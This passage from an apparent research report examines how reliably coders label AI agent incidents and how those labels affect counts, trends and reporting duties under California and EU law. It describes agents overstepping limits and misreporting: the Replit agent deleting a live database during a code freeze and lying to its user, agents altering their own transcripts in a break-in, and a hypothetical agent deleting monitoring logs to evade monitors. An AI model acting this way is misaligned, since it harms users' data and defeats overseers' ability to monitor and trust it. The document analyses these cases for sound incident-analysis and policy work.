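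Ranganathan and colleagues also report raw agreement of about 90%, which is slightly too low for that kappa. With about 60% of all the incidents in one category and 20% in another, 28 matches out of 31 would give a kappa of about 0.83, and 29 (94%) would give about 0.89. The team most likely rounded 94% down to "about 90%", but agreement was high in either case.

The engineers had several advantages over someone who codes from news stories. They knew how the service worked and could read its logs, dashboards and post-mortems. They also chose among four technical causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. They didn't have to judge what a person wanted or what information a model had, and the rulebook listed concrete examples under each cause, such as memory leaks and invalid model weights.

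If an incident had several causes, the engineers also had a tie-break rule, which was to choose the one that came first in the incident summary. A rule like this produces agreement almost automatically, but it makes the label depend on the order in which the summary was written. With a delegation chain, it could lead every coder to label the incident after whatever the reporter mentioned first, which will often be the most dramatic event rather than the one that explains the harm.

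The second study, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), sorted 50 incidents into six classes of failure, including drift in a model's behaviour, infrastructure problems, and failures of safety and compliance. Thirty-six of the incidents came from public sources, and Bajaj constructed the other 14 from anonymised patterns. An engineer at Meta labelled 20 of the 50 using only the class definitions and incident descriptions. The engineer and Bajaj agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00.

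Coders who would differ on about one incident in seven over the long run could still match on 20 out of 20, so this result is weaker evidence that the classes are unambiguous than Bajaj takes it to be. Bajaj also discloses that the annotator wrote a related paper on AI failures, so the two may have started with similar ideas about how systems fail.

The descriptions may also have made the classes easy to recognise. A keyword program that used only the titles and descriptions assigned the same class as Bajaj to 49 of the 50 incidents. The keywords had been tuned on those incidents, so the score doesn't predict how well the program would classify others, but it shows that the texts contained words that pointed to the class.

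In one group of borderline cases, a chatbot had invented legal advice or citations. The cause, a fault in the model, suggested one class, while the consequence, legal liability, suggested another. Both coders chose the consequence, although the annotator had received no worked examples. Two other people might have chosen the cause. Delegation chains raise the same kind of choice between the first failure and the last, and this study provides no evidence that coders in general would resolve it the same way.

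### Incidents with AI agents

The closest existing evidence on agents comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of breakdown in the interaction between a person and an agent. Two coders independently labelled 139 of the incidents. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the types of breakdown and was 0.95 for how much autonomy the agent had. In an earlier test on 50 candidate incidents, kappa was 0.85 for whether an incident belonged in the study.

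These are good results for incidents that coders know mainly from press reports. But the coders could answer most of the questions without deciding what the agent knew. For example, a breakdown counts as a "boundary violation" if the agent goes beyond what its user understood they had delegated. The Replit deletion seems to fit that description whether or not the agent realised that its commands would reach live data, so two coders who disagree about whether it was "misalignment" or a "mistake" could both choose it.

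Autonomy was easier still to code. The coders recorded it as low if the user took part in each step and high if the agent carried on by itself between the user's inputs, and reports usually make clear which happened. Wang, Zhu and colleagues considered finer distinctions, such as which actions needed approval, but found that reports seldom covered them consistently enough to code.

The two coders had also drafted the categories themselves, from 200 incidents. They then worked with the rest of the team to split or merge categories, and relabelled the incidents after each revision. By the end they had probably discussed most of the hard cases. Someone who had only the written codebook might agree with them less. The study also leaves out much of what makes delegation chains difficult, because it covers breakdowns between people and agents, not faults in handoffs between agents.

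Most of the 32 disagreements between the two models in *The CASE Framework* were about whether an incident involved an agent acting over several steps, and few were about which layer of the system had failed. Coders in a study of delegation chains would face this problem before they reached the four labels, because if they can't agree on which incidents contain a chain, they will label different sets of incidents.

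Letting coders apply several labels may not avoid disagreement. In the same work, each model could add secondary codes to its main one, but on average the two models shared only 17% of the secondary codes that either had chosen for an incident. Coders told to add any other label that fits must decide for themselves how thorough to be, so one may stop at the obvious label while another lists everything that might have contributed. A codebook that allows several labels therefore has to require a yes or no for each one.

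### CSET's double annotation

Agreement figures for a larger set of human labels may be easy to obtain. Between June 2022 and June 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a scheme for classifying harm from AI and applied it to nearly 300 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their labels, and the team checked a random selection again before publication. CSET has since stopped the work.

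An early version of the scheme had a field for intent. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as "deliberate or expected" and 24 as unclear. An incident was "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved more or less as at least one of the people responsible for it expected, so the category could include cases in which nobody wanted harm. The annotators had the full reports but still marked almost a quarter of the incidents as unclear.

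Another field came close to DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistake. Annotators recorded a "specification" failure if the system's behaviour didn't match the true intentions of its designer or operator, and a "robustness" failure if the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs. They could choose more than one answer, and recorded 45 specification failures, 35 robustness failures and 22 incidents as unknown or unclear. The match with DeepMind's labels is only rough, because a specification failure didn't require the system to know anything. The first labels from each pair of annotators would still be the best available clue to whether people can tell a fault in a system's aims from a fault in its circumstances. The AI Incident Database gives the totals for this field but no measure of agreement.

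The AI Incident Database hosts some annotators' labels for a later version of the scheme as separate sets, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Anyone could use these sets to calculate kappa for the incidents that two people both labelled. The fields include whether somebody built or deployed the system to do harm and whether the system's behaviour is clearly linked to the outcome. It would be necessary to check whether annotators changed their entries after the peer review, because if they did, kappa would partly measure how well the review worked.

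These labels would provide little information about chains of agents. One field records whether the AI system was interacting with another AI system, but the instructions describe this as very rare and give as examples two chatbots in conversation and a crash between two autonomous vehicles. The annotators also finished before most of the incidents in which delegation causes problems for coders.

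### No figure for the four labels

No published study appears to measure how often coders agree on DeepMind's four labels, either for AI incidents in general or for delegation chains. That rate is the most important number for anyone who wants to count incidents by these labels. The 0.42 in the invented example is an illustration, not an estimate.

Even perfect agreement on a similar-sounding label wouldn't show that coders agree about misalignment in DeepMind's sense. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), for example, "misalignment" means that a system showed the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, such as being too imaginative for a task that called for a practical approach. The paper used a model to assess whether the incident would still have happened without that mismatch.

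In the neighbouring studies, coders agreed well about things that a report usually states, such as whether a person approved each step. They agreed less about how a failure came about, and they had particular trouble separating malicious use from merely improper use. We can guess from these results that agreement on misuse would be fairly high when there is an obvious attacker and lower when a user broke the rules for unclear reasons. Agreement on misalignment and mistake is probably lower still, because choosing between them depends on what a model could have predicted, and public reports seldom include evidence of that.

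Measuring agreement wouldn't take a large project. Kumar and colleagues' 487 records of agent incidents are an obvious source for the sample. If the true figures were close to those in the invented example, two coders would need to label about 180 incidents to estimate kappa to within 0.1. To learn anything useful about structural risk, they would need many more incidents or a sample chosen to include structural-risk cases.

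## What disagreement does to counts, trends and legal categories

In the invented set of 100 incidents, the coders' totals for misalignment were similar (25 for coder A and 22 for coder B), but they agreed on only 10 cases, and at least one of them chose the label for 37. A safety team that studied only coder A's 25 cases would read 15 that coder B classified differently and miss 12 that coder B considered misalignment.

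The totals are similar because the disagreements nearly cancel out, with 15 incidents in one direction and 12 in the other. Disagreements may not cancel in the next batch, and errors that both coders make don't cancel at all.

### How labelling errors distort a trend

Suppose every incident has a correct label, and coders catch 70% of the true misalignment cases but wrongly add the label to 10% of the other incidents. If 10 incidents out of 100 are truly misalignment, the coders find 7 of them and add 9 of the remaining 90. They record a share of 16% instead of 10%, and more than half of the incidents they label as misalignment are something else.

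A year later the true share has doubled to 20%. The coders now find 14 of the 20 true cases and wrongly include 8 of the other 80, so they report a share of 22%, little more than a third higher than their figure the year before.

Suppose instead that the true share stays at 10%, but the database adopts a new codebook with a looser description of misalignment, and wrong additions rise from 10% to 15%. The recorded share rises to 20.5% solely because the codebook changed.

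| Per 100 incidents | True cases | Caught | Wrongly added | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 7 | 9 | 16% |
| True share doubles | 20 | 14 | 8 | 22% |
| Only the codebook changes | 10 | 7 | 13.5 | 20.5% |

Readers who see only the published percentages can't confidently tell the last two rows apart. A larger database wouldn't help much. With 1,600 incidents, the size of the MIT tracker, the margin of sampling error around 16% is less than two percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for misclassified incidents.

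An analyst who knew the error rates could correct for them. The recorded share equals 10% plus 0.6 times the true share, so she would subtract 10 percentage points from the recorded 16% and divide by 0.6 to recover the true 10%. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed error rates. She would estimate a true share of about 17% if she assumed that coders wrongly add 5% of the other incidents instead of 10%, and about 2% if she assumed 15%.

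These rates can't be calculated from kappa alone. Two coders who independently made the errors in the first row would have a kappa of about 0.24, but many other combinations of error rates and true shares would produce the same figure. Measuring the rates requires comparing the coders' labels with correct ones, which nobody has for most incidents. A panel's consensus can substitute for correct labels, but the panel has usually read the same news stories as the coders. If the definition leaves a case undecided, as when an orchestrator drops a rule from its summary, there is no correct label until the codebook specifies one.

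### The Agent Incident Registry

An analyst can still show how much a result depends on doubtful labels, even if she doesn't know which of them are wrong. Kumar and colleagues do this with the Agent Incident Registry, whose 487 records cover events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has one of four causal roles, and a separate field for whether a real party suffered a real consequence:

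| Causal role | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| Someone targeted the AI system | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| The source only drew a response from the system | 2 | 0 |

The role is debatable in 113 of the records. Among records in which the agent acted, leaving these out hardly changes the share that involve harm, which is then 32% (100 of 315). Kumar and colleagues also calculated the lowest and highest shares that reassigning the debatable records could produce. The share is 27% if a debatable record counts as "the agent acted" only when it involves no harm, and 42% if it counts only when it involves harm.

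This range is useful because it can be calculated without knowing the correct classifications, but it isn't a confidence interval. Its extremes are unlikely because they require every doubtful case to be resolved in the same direction. The range also covers only the doubts that the registry's curator noticed, so it leaves out records that looked clear to the curator but that another coder would have classified differently.

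An independent second coder could have found such records. The registry's second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. A reviewer who reads "the agent acted" before reading the source will tend to look for reasons to accept it. Kumar and colleagues therefore publish no agreement statistic, which is the right decision because a high figure would have meant little.

The registry combines real attacks and accidents with flaws that researchers found and reported. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and accidents, but in only 5 of the 285 that came from researchers. The overall share of 33% therefore depends mainly on how many researchers published their findings, and even with perfect labels it wouldn't be the chance that an agent does harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involve harm. Leaving out one prolific research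 website raises that figure to 31%.

The registry's figures on autonomy are easy to misread in the same way. Among those 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of the cases with simple assistants and 54% of the cases with fully autonomous agents. But researchers' findings make up most of the assistant records and fewer than half of the autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources. They got 42% for assistants, 41% and 34% for the two levels in between, and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The steep rise disappears, though some of these groups are too small for firm conclusions.

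Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so the company could benefit from alarming numbers. But they advise against using the registry to rank vendors, estimate how common failures are, or claim that autonomy causes harm.

### Consistent machines

A language model can label thousands of incidents without fatigue or memory lapses. If it is as consistent as the best model in the MIT pilot, an incident's label depends little on when the model reads it, which removes one source of noise.

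A model can give identical answers on every run and still be biased. If it missed 30% of true misalignment cases and wrongly added 10% of the others, it would report a misalignment share of 16% when the true share was 10%, and averaging many runs wouldn't correct that. MIT looked for bias in the models' ratings of legal risk level and found that 43% of the errors were too high and 57% too low, which it doesn't consider a strong tendency. But those figures combine every model and prompt that MIT tested, so a model that rates too high could offset one that rates too low. A tracker that relied on either model would still be biased.

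A total can also be correct even when some of the cases counted are wrong, because missed cases and wrongly added ones can roughly cancel out. If a model misses 3 of 10 true cases and wrongly adds 3 others, the total is still 10, but 3 of the cases it lists are wrong.

A constant bias distorts trends less than shares. If the same model labels every year's reports with the same instructions, and its error rates stay the same, then a rise from 16% to 22% reflects a real increase, though the true increase is larger. Stable error rates are hard to guarantee because the reports can change even if the model doesn't. If companies that used to write about "bugs" begin to write about "misaligned behaviour", a model that relies on their wording will label more incidents as misalignment, even if the incidents themselves haven't changed.

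Changing the model has the same effect as changing the codebook. MIT plans to relabel all the reports with its new model and revised instructions, which is better than using them only for new incidents because old and new cases will then be labelled the same way. The tracker's past figures may change as a result, so comparing percentages from the old and new versions will measure the change of model as well as any change in the world.

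### What weak agreement allows

Searching for similar cases still works when coders disagree. An engineer whose agent has just deleted a customer's files can search for both "mistake" and "misalignment" and ignore the results that don't help. She loses a few minutes to a wrong label, provided she doesn't rely on only one label.

The lessons from a single incident hardly depend on its label. Whether coders call the Replit deletion a mistake or misalignment, a company can learn from it to keep test and live databases separate, and to enforce a code freeze through permissions instead of asking the agent to respect it.

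Incident records can also reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents in which an attacker plants instructions in all 1,054 test cases. The registry has 92 records of failures without an attacker, which the benchmark never tests. Even if coders had mislabelled a third of those records, about 60 would remain, so the gap can be shown without an accurate estimate of the share of failures that involve no attacker.

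Shares and rankings by cause don't have that protection. In the 100-incident example, each coder classified 35 incidents as mistakes and 30 as misuse, so mistakes ranked first and misuse second. If an analyst counts only the incidents the coders agree on, misuse ranks first, with 24 incidents to 20 for mistakes. If she counts every incident that at least one coder put in a category, misalignment passes misuse for second place, 37 to 36. A funder who wanted to support work on the two largest problems could choose differently depending on which ranking he saw.

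Trends are just as weak unless the change is very large. If the recorded share of misalignment rose from 16% to 60%, a looser codebook could explain the rise only if coders had begun to mislabel well over half of all other incidents as misalignment, and somebody would notice that many errors. Most published changes are much smaller. People outside the field already use such figures. According to MIT, *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used its tracker to describe incident trends.

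Aviation shows that a collection of incident reports can be valuable without providing reliable counts. NASA runs a voluntary system in which aviation workers report safety problems, and Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, the reports can't establish how often problems occur or provide a stable trend. Kumar and colleagues also mention a public database of data breaches, which carries a warning that legal requirements affect which breaches become public. AI incident databases may soon have the same distortion, since some developers now have a legal duty to report.

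### California's duty to report deception

Lawmakers don't use DeepMind's four labels, but their definitions can depend on some of the same disputed facts. California's main law on the most capable models is SB 53, which is available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

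- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
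- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm, so loss of control doesn't qualify if nobody gets hurt. Deception can qualify without harm. As Sidhu and colleagues observe, a developer's duty to report an event before any harm has occurred therefore depends on the deception clause. New York has adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act.

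A contested label could decide whether a developer has to report an incident under this clause. Suppose an agent that maintains a large developer's servers deletes a month of monitoring logs while freeing up disk space. One engineer calls this a mistake, because nothing the agent had read showed that anyone needed the logs. Another calls it misalignment, because she thinks the agent learned to delete the evidence after being stopped in earlier runs whenever the monitors flagged it. If the first engineer is right, the developer has no duty to report, because there was no deception. But if the second is right and the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days to report it and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't.

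Classifying an incident as misalignment wouldn't by itself settle the legal question, because an agent can knowingly cause harm, in DeepMind's broad sense of "knowingly", without deceiving anyone. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control". The developer initially decides whether its own model deceived it, using logs that outsiders can't see, and it has an obvious interest in calling the incident a mistake.

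The clause also depends on whom the agent deceives. Replit's agent gave a false account of its actions to its user, not to the model's developer, so it wouldn't meet the definition. A sub-agent that lies to its orchestrator wouldn't meet it either, unless the lie also helped it get around the developer's controls.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow the definition is. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, considers this a mistake. Nobody was hurt, and no report suggests damage close to $1 billion. The deception clause is a closer call because some agents had altered their own transcripts. However, the obvious tests that the investigators found are hard to present as attempts to deceive OpenAI. Hidden changes might have led to a different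 answer.

OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would depend on what the model did to the outside organisation, so nobody would have to decide whether the model had deceived its developer.

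From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated figures each year on the incidents it has reviewed. If one developer classifies the deletion of logs as deception and another classifies it as an error, the totals will reflect that difference. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so nobody outside government will be able to look up the cases and recode them. Slow structural harms won't appear in the figures if they never amount to "a single incident", and they rarely enter the public databases either.

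### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Loss of control and deception don't count unless they lead to one of these results.

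The Act requires two groups of companies to report incidents. The first group provides high-risk systems, such as some of those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what these companies should report, although the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The second group provides the most capable general-purpose models, and the draft doesn't cover these companies.

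We can test the draft on the lost hospital backups if we assume that the storage agent counts as high-risk, though it may well not. The Commission lists unrecoverable patient data as a sign of irreversible disruption. If the disruption is also serious, the provider has two days to report it instead of the usual 15. This duty doesn't depend on whether the agent knew about the retention rule, so coders who disagree about "mistake" and "misalignment" would still agree on the duty.

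The difference between misuse and mistake could matter more. The draft limits the duty to report to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected use or errors. The provider has to report when the honest manager asks for savings and the agent deletes too much, but if the dishonest manager sends the same message to destroy evidence, the provider can argue that nobody could have foreseen that use. The manager who ignored a warning is harder to place. He made a user error, but people in a hurry skip approval steps so often that a provider should probably expect it.

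The reporting duty already applies to general-purpose models, but its limits are unclear in practice. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a message board between May and July. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about this. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson who said OpenAI had filed no formal report on the separate "RubyGems" incident. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

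EU and Californian reporting rules treat the Hugging Face break-in differently. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report it under the EU's rules, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. A database built from official reports could therefore include the break-in if it used European sources and omit it if it used Californian ones.

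Of the four labels, "structural" could change a legal duty most in the EU. Under the draft guidance, an incident or malfunction is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". A structural harm can fail that test for every system involved. Suppose the hospital agents' race for saline leaves a clinic without supplies and a patient dies. Suppose also that the agents come from twelve providers and all count as high-risk. If the shortage would have happened even if any one agent had been absent, each provider can argue that its system didn't cause the death, and none has to report.

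A regulator could answer that the words "in its concrete form" prevent this. Without one hospital's orders, the stock would have lasted a few minutes longer, and this clinic might have got its delivery while another went without. On that reading, each of the twelve providers has to report the death within ten days. The same ten minutes of buying would therefore produce either no official reports or twelve, depending on how the phrase is interpreted.

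## A coding procedure for delegation chains

Coders who choose different labels may already have disagreed about an earlier question, such as whether an agent had read a rule. They can find that disagreement only if both wrote down their answers before choosing a label, so the procedure below asks them to do this. The proposed procedure combines practices from existing databases and studies, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

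1. Decide which events belong to the incident, and check the record against the most detailed source available.
2. List the links in the chain. For each link, record the instruction it received, the authority it held, the information it had, the action it took, and any departure from its instruction.
3. For the whole incident, record who intended harm, who knew that harm would follow, and which single change would have prevented it. Mark each answer as established, inferred or unknown.
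4. Use these answers to decide whether each of the four labels applies, and allow more than one.
5. If the database needs one main label, choose it with a published tie-break rule and store it in its own field.
6. Have a second coder repeat steps 2 to 4 without seeing the first coder's answers. Measure agreement, settle the differences, and publish the answers that both coders gave before they discussed them.

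### Checking the sources and filling in the links

Many records need correcting before anyone labels them. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 they collected for ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding reported incidents as experiments. AI agents compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a security advisory. The errors were usually in a number, a date or a model name. Most of these corrections probably wouldn't change a label, but a wrong model name would mislead anyone retesting the model.

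For each entry about a link, the coder should copy the passage that supports it. Allmendinger and colleagues required a quotation and an explanation for every label. Kumar and colleagues admitted no record without a quotation, but they also warn that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. If a company announces that attackers deceived its agent, the quotation establishes that the company said so, but the coder is still inferring what the agent believed.

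Authority needs two entries, one for what the link was allowed to do and one for what it did. Kumar and colleagues code an agent's autonomy by the authority it exercised in the event, regardless of how autonomous its maker says it is. They class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, within a task its user had delegated. This is a sensible way to compare incidents, but a permission that an agent held and didn't use may also need fixing, so the coder should record it if a source mentions it.

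A departure is a difference between what a link did and the instruction it received. Coders shouldn't measure it against the original request, because a sub-agent can't disobey a rule it never received. Recording departures this way shows where in the chain the instruction changed. To describe a departure, coders can use Ezell and colleagues' distinction between an agent's errors of observation, understanding, decision and execution. An agent that never opened the file containing a retention rule made an error of observation. An agent that read the rule but thought backups were exempt made an error of understanding.

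### Three questions about the whole incident

The three marks in step 3 extend the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy's practice of separating known causes from potential ones. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, labelling causes as known or potential lets later editors upgrade or downgrade a judgement as evidence arrives. "Established" should mean that a log, a court finding, an admission or a similar source shows the fact directly. "Inferred" means that the coder reasoned from other facts, and she should write down that reasoning. "Unknown" means that she looked and found too little evidence to support an answer.

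A judgment that nobody intended harm also needs a mark, usually "inferred" or "unknown", because a news story that mentions no malicious actor is weak evidence that there was none. Recording intent in a separate field, with its evidence attached, can also satisfy Atherton and McGregor's rule that descriptions leave out the editor's view of intent. Readers can then see that the coder inferred a motive and that no court found one.

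The coder answers the question about knowledge for each link. This means recording what each agent had read and, if anyone has tested it, what the agent could recognise.

The question about prevention may have several correct answers. Wang and colleagues took 208 simulated sessions in which an agent had caused harm and stopped each one just before the first harmful step. They let the same model choose that step again five times, with one thing changed, such as a warning about the danger or less pressure in the task. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, two or more changes did. Two coders who each name one change can therefore name different ones and both be right. The coder should list every change that would probably have worked.

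### From the answers to the labels

DeepMind's definitions leave several questions open, and the codebook must settle them before coders can derive a label. The version below counts outsiders as users and judges each agent by its own knowledge. At each link in the chain, the relevant developer is whoever made the agent there. For structural risk, the codebook uses the counterfactual definition and considers only changes that one party could reasonably have made given what it knew.

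| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A person used an agent in the chain in order to cause the harm, against the wishes of that agent's developer |
| Misalignment | An agent's output led to the harm because of something in the model or its training that its developer would disapprove of |
| Mistake | An agent's short sequence of outputs caused the harm, the agent lacked the information or ability to foresee it, and no person wanted the harm |
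| Structural risk | The harm arose from how several parties' actions combined, and no single party could reasonably have prevented it |

The coder answers "yes", "no" or "undetermined" for every label. For misalignment and mistake, she also names the link in the chain where it occurred. A single output from one agent can't be both, but an orchestrator can be misaligned while its sub-agent makes a mistake. A label is only as certain as the least certain answer it depends on, so a finding of misalignment that relies on an inference about what the agent knew is itself inferred.

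"None fits" is the right entry only if all four answers are "no". The staff error in Anthropic's misconfigured tests is an example, if the coder considers that error alone. When the Swedish broadcaster disputed that an AI agent had deleted its show, the right entry was "undetermined". Putting both cases under "other" would hide that the scheme lacks a category for the first and that the second needs more evidence. If a coder has all the facts but still can't classify the case from the codebook, she should report the gap to whoever maintains it, who can add a rule and have earlier cases recoded.

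### Four ways to break a tie

Some database maintainers will still want one main label for each incident, for charts or search results. Coders could base it on the consequence, the first failure, the failure that was easiest to prevent, or the cause closest to the agent's decision.

These rules give different answers for the variant of the hospital case in which the orchestrator's summary dropped the retention rule. Suppose the backup files were named only with numbers, so the storage agent couldn't recognise them as patient records. Suppose also that, in repeated runs, the orchestrator passes such rules on when its task has no savings target and usually drops them when there is one. The orchestrator can therefore pass them on, and the cause of the omission lies in the model.

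| Tie-break rule | What the coder labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the agent's decision | The storage agent deleted files without having the rule | Mistake |
| Consequence | The hospital lost records it had to keep | A compliance failure, which isn't one of the four labels |
| First failure | The orchestrator left the rule out of its summary | Misalignment |
| Most preventable failure | The vendor let its agent delete files without approval | None of the four fits |

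Two coders who followed the same rule would probably agree, and would agree again a month later. But the facts are the same in every row, so we can't tell from their agreement which result is correct.

Wang and colleagues use the rule about the agent's decision. This rule needs the least evidence, because a report of a deletion nearly always describes the deletion. In a long chain, however, it will usually select the last agent, so a database that relies on it will undercount faulty handoffs.

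When a chatbot had invented legal advice, the two coders in Bajaj's study classified the case by its consequence. Coders can't use this rule to choose between DeepMind's four labels, because all four describe how harm comes about.

Looking for the first failure directs attention to the handoff, where chains often go wrong. But the result depends on where the coder starts. The vendor designed its agent without an approval step long before the manager asked for savings, so a coder who goes back that far will get a different answer. The codebook could set the person's request as the starting point.

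The prevention rule comes closest to what Ezell and colleagues recommend. When a factor could fit two of their categories, they advise filing it under the one that best helps people find a remedy. They offer this as guidance for investigators and don't claim it makes coders agree. It may not, because the vendor will think the customer could easily have asked for approvals, and the customer will think the vendor could have required them.

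A tie-break rule can raise agreement between coders without anyone learning anything new about the incidents. In the invented set of 100 incidents, 19 were cases that one coder called misalignment and the other a mistake, and kappa was 0.42. If a rule makes both coders choose "mistake" in all 19, they agree on 77 incidents and kappa rises to 0.66. If it makes them choose "misalignment" instead, they also agree on 77, and kappa rises to 0.68. Both coders call 10 incidents misalignment under the first rule and 29 under the second.

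Coders should therefore measure agreement on the answers they gave before the tie-break. The rule about the agent's decision is a reasonable default for choosing a main label, as long as the database states which rule it used and publishes every label the coder found.

### How ROGUE-AI labelled its incidents

Wang and colleagues labelled each of their incidents by setting, root cause, adversary (if any), harm, whether reproducing the incident would require training a model, and whether a decision by the agent caused the harm. Their appendix defines eleven root causes. For example, "wrong target" means that the agent acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount. "Instruction disregard" means that it broke an explicit rule from its user or owner. "Unchecked authority" means that it did roughly what it was asked but took a drastic step that a human process would have held up for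 approval. This last label applies only if no other cause does.

Even with a tie-break rule, coders could disagree about how to apply this list. The Replit agent broke a code freeze, which is the appendix's example of instruction disregard. It also changed a live database when it may have meant to change a test copy, which sounds like a wrong target. Coders would have to decide which of these was closer to the agent's decision. They could apply either label without deciding whether the agent knew that harm would follow, so neither label can replace "misalignment" or "mistake".

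Two models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the incidents independently, using the same guide and records. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.65 on whether the agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 on the question about the adversary.

The two models disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, more than half of the collection. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, labelled those incidents, and the majority answer became final. All three models differed on 22 individual labels. For those labels, another model applied the guide's tie-break rules and recorded its reasons. One of the researchers then made the final decision.

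Two later checks found different levels of agreement with the final labels. In one, a researcher read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with the labels for adversary and root cause every time. The paper doesn't describe this check as blind. In the other, GPT-5.6-luna labelled 72 incidents again without seeing the final labels. It matched the root cause in 55 of them, or 76%, for a kappa of 0.70. It also matched the label for whether there was an adversary in 66 of the 72, but kappa was only 0.68 because adversaries were rare in this group. This check wasn't fully independent either, because the same model had helped settle the original disagreements.

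### Training, double coding and adjudication

Human coders could train on constructed cases, such as the one about the hospital's backups, where changing one fact should change a particular answer. A coder who still chooses "mistake" after learning that the manager wanted the scans destroyed has misunderstood the rules. Coders should then practise on real records that won't be in the final set.

*Lessons for Editors* describes how the team behind CSET's harm classification scheme repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and process. These revisions reduced the differences between annotators but didn't eliminate them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Coders who train together for long enough may come to share unwritten habits, so at least one coder in the reliability test should have had no part in writing the codebook.

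The second coder must work blind, unlike the second reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' registry. Allmendinger and colleagues used a 10% sample, which is enough for a collection of 9,001 incidents. But a tenth of Kumar and colleagues' 487 records would be 49, far fewer than the 180 or so needed for a reasonably precise kappa. In a collection this small, two people should code every incident that involves a delegation chain. If models do the coding, they should come from different companies, as in ROGUE-AI, so that they are less likely to share a bias.

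An adjudicator, preferably a third person, then reads both sets of answers and the quotations behind them. If one coder missed a passage, the adjudicator corrects the entry. If both coders read the same passage but drew different conclusions, the adjudicator can choose one but should mark it as inferred and keep the other. Disagreements about what the codebook means go to its maintainers. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to briefly note important departures from their rules, and an adjudicator should do the same.

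The database should publish both coders' original answers next to the final ones, using pseudonyms for the coders if necessary. Anyone could then calculate agreement, try a different tie-break rule, or check whether the adjudicator usually sided with the same coder. The AI Incident Database already hosts separate sets of labels from some of CSET's annotators, so publishing both coders' answers needs no new kind of infrastructure.

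### The cost of more fields

One objection to this procedure is that it takes longer than choosing one of four categories and gives coders more to disagree about. The many disagreements over ROGUE-AI's six fields support the second point.

But those disagreements are more useful than a disagreement about a single label. Wang and colleagues know which definition to improve because their labellers had more trouble with the agent's decision than with the adversary. If one coder had written only "mistake" and another only "misalignment", nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts, the definition, or which agent they were describing.

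Filling in fields is cheap when models do it. Wang and colleagues put the cost of labelling their incidents and preparing the reported claims for testing at $3.82. Finding out what happened can cost far more. METR (2026) estimates that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, which pay for running AI models. Human coders would cost more than $3.82, but they too would probably spend most of their time looking for evidence.

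Sources often lack this information. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the tools that the agent could use are unknown for all 487 records, and the sources for 390 don't show whether any safeguard worked. Filling in a long form with "unknown" in every row would waste coders' time. A database could use a short form, with the four labels and the three questions, and add the full table of links only when a source describes at least one handoff.

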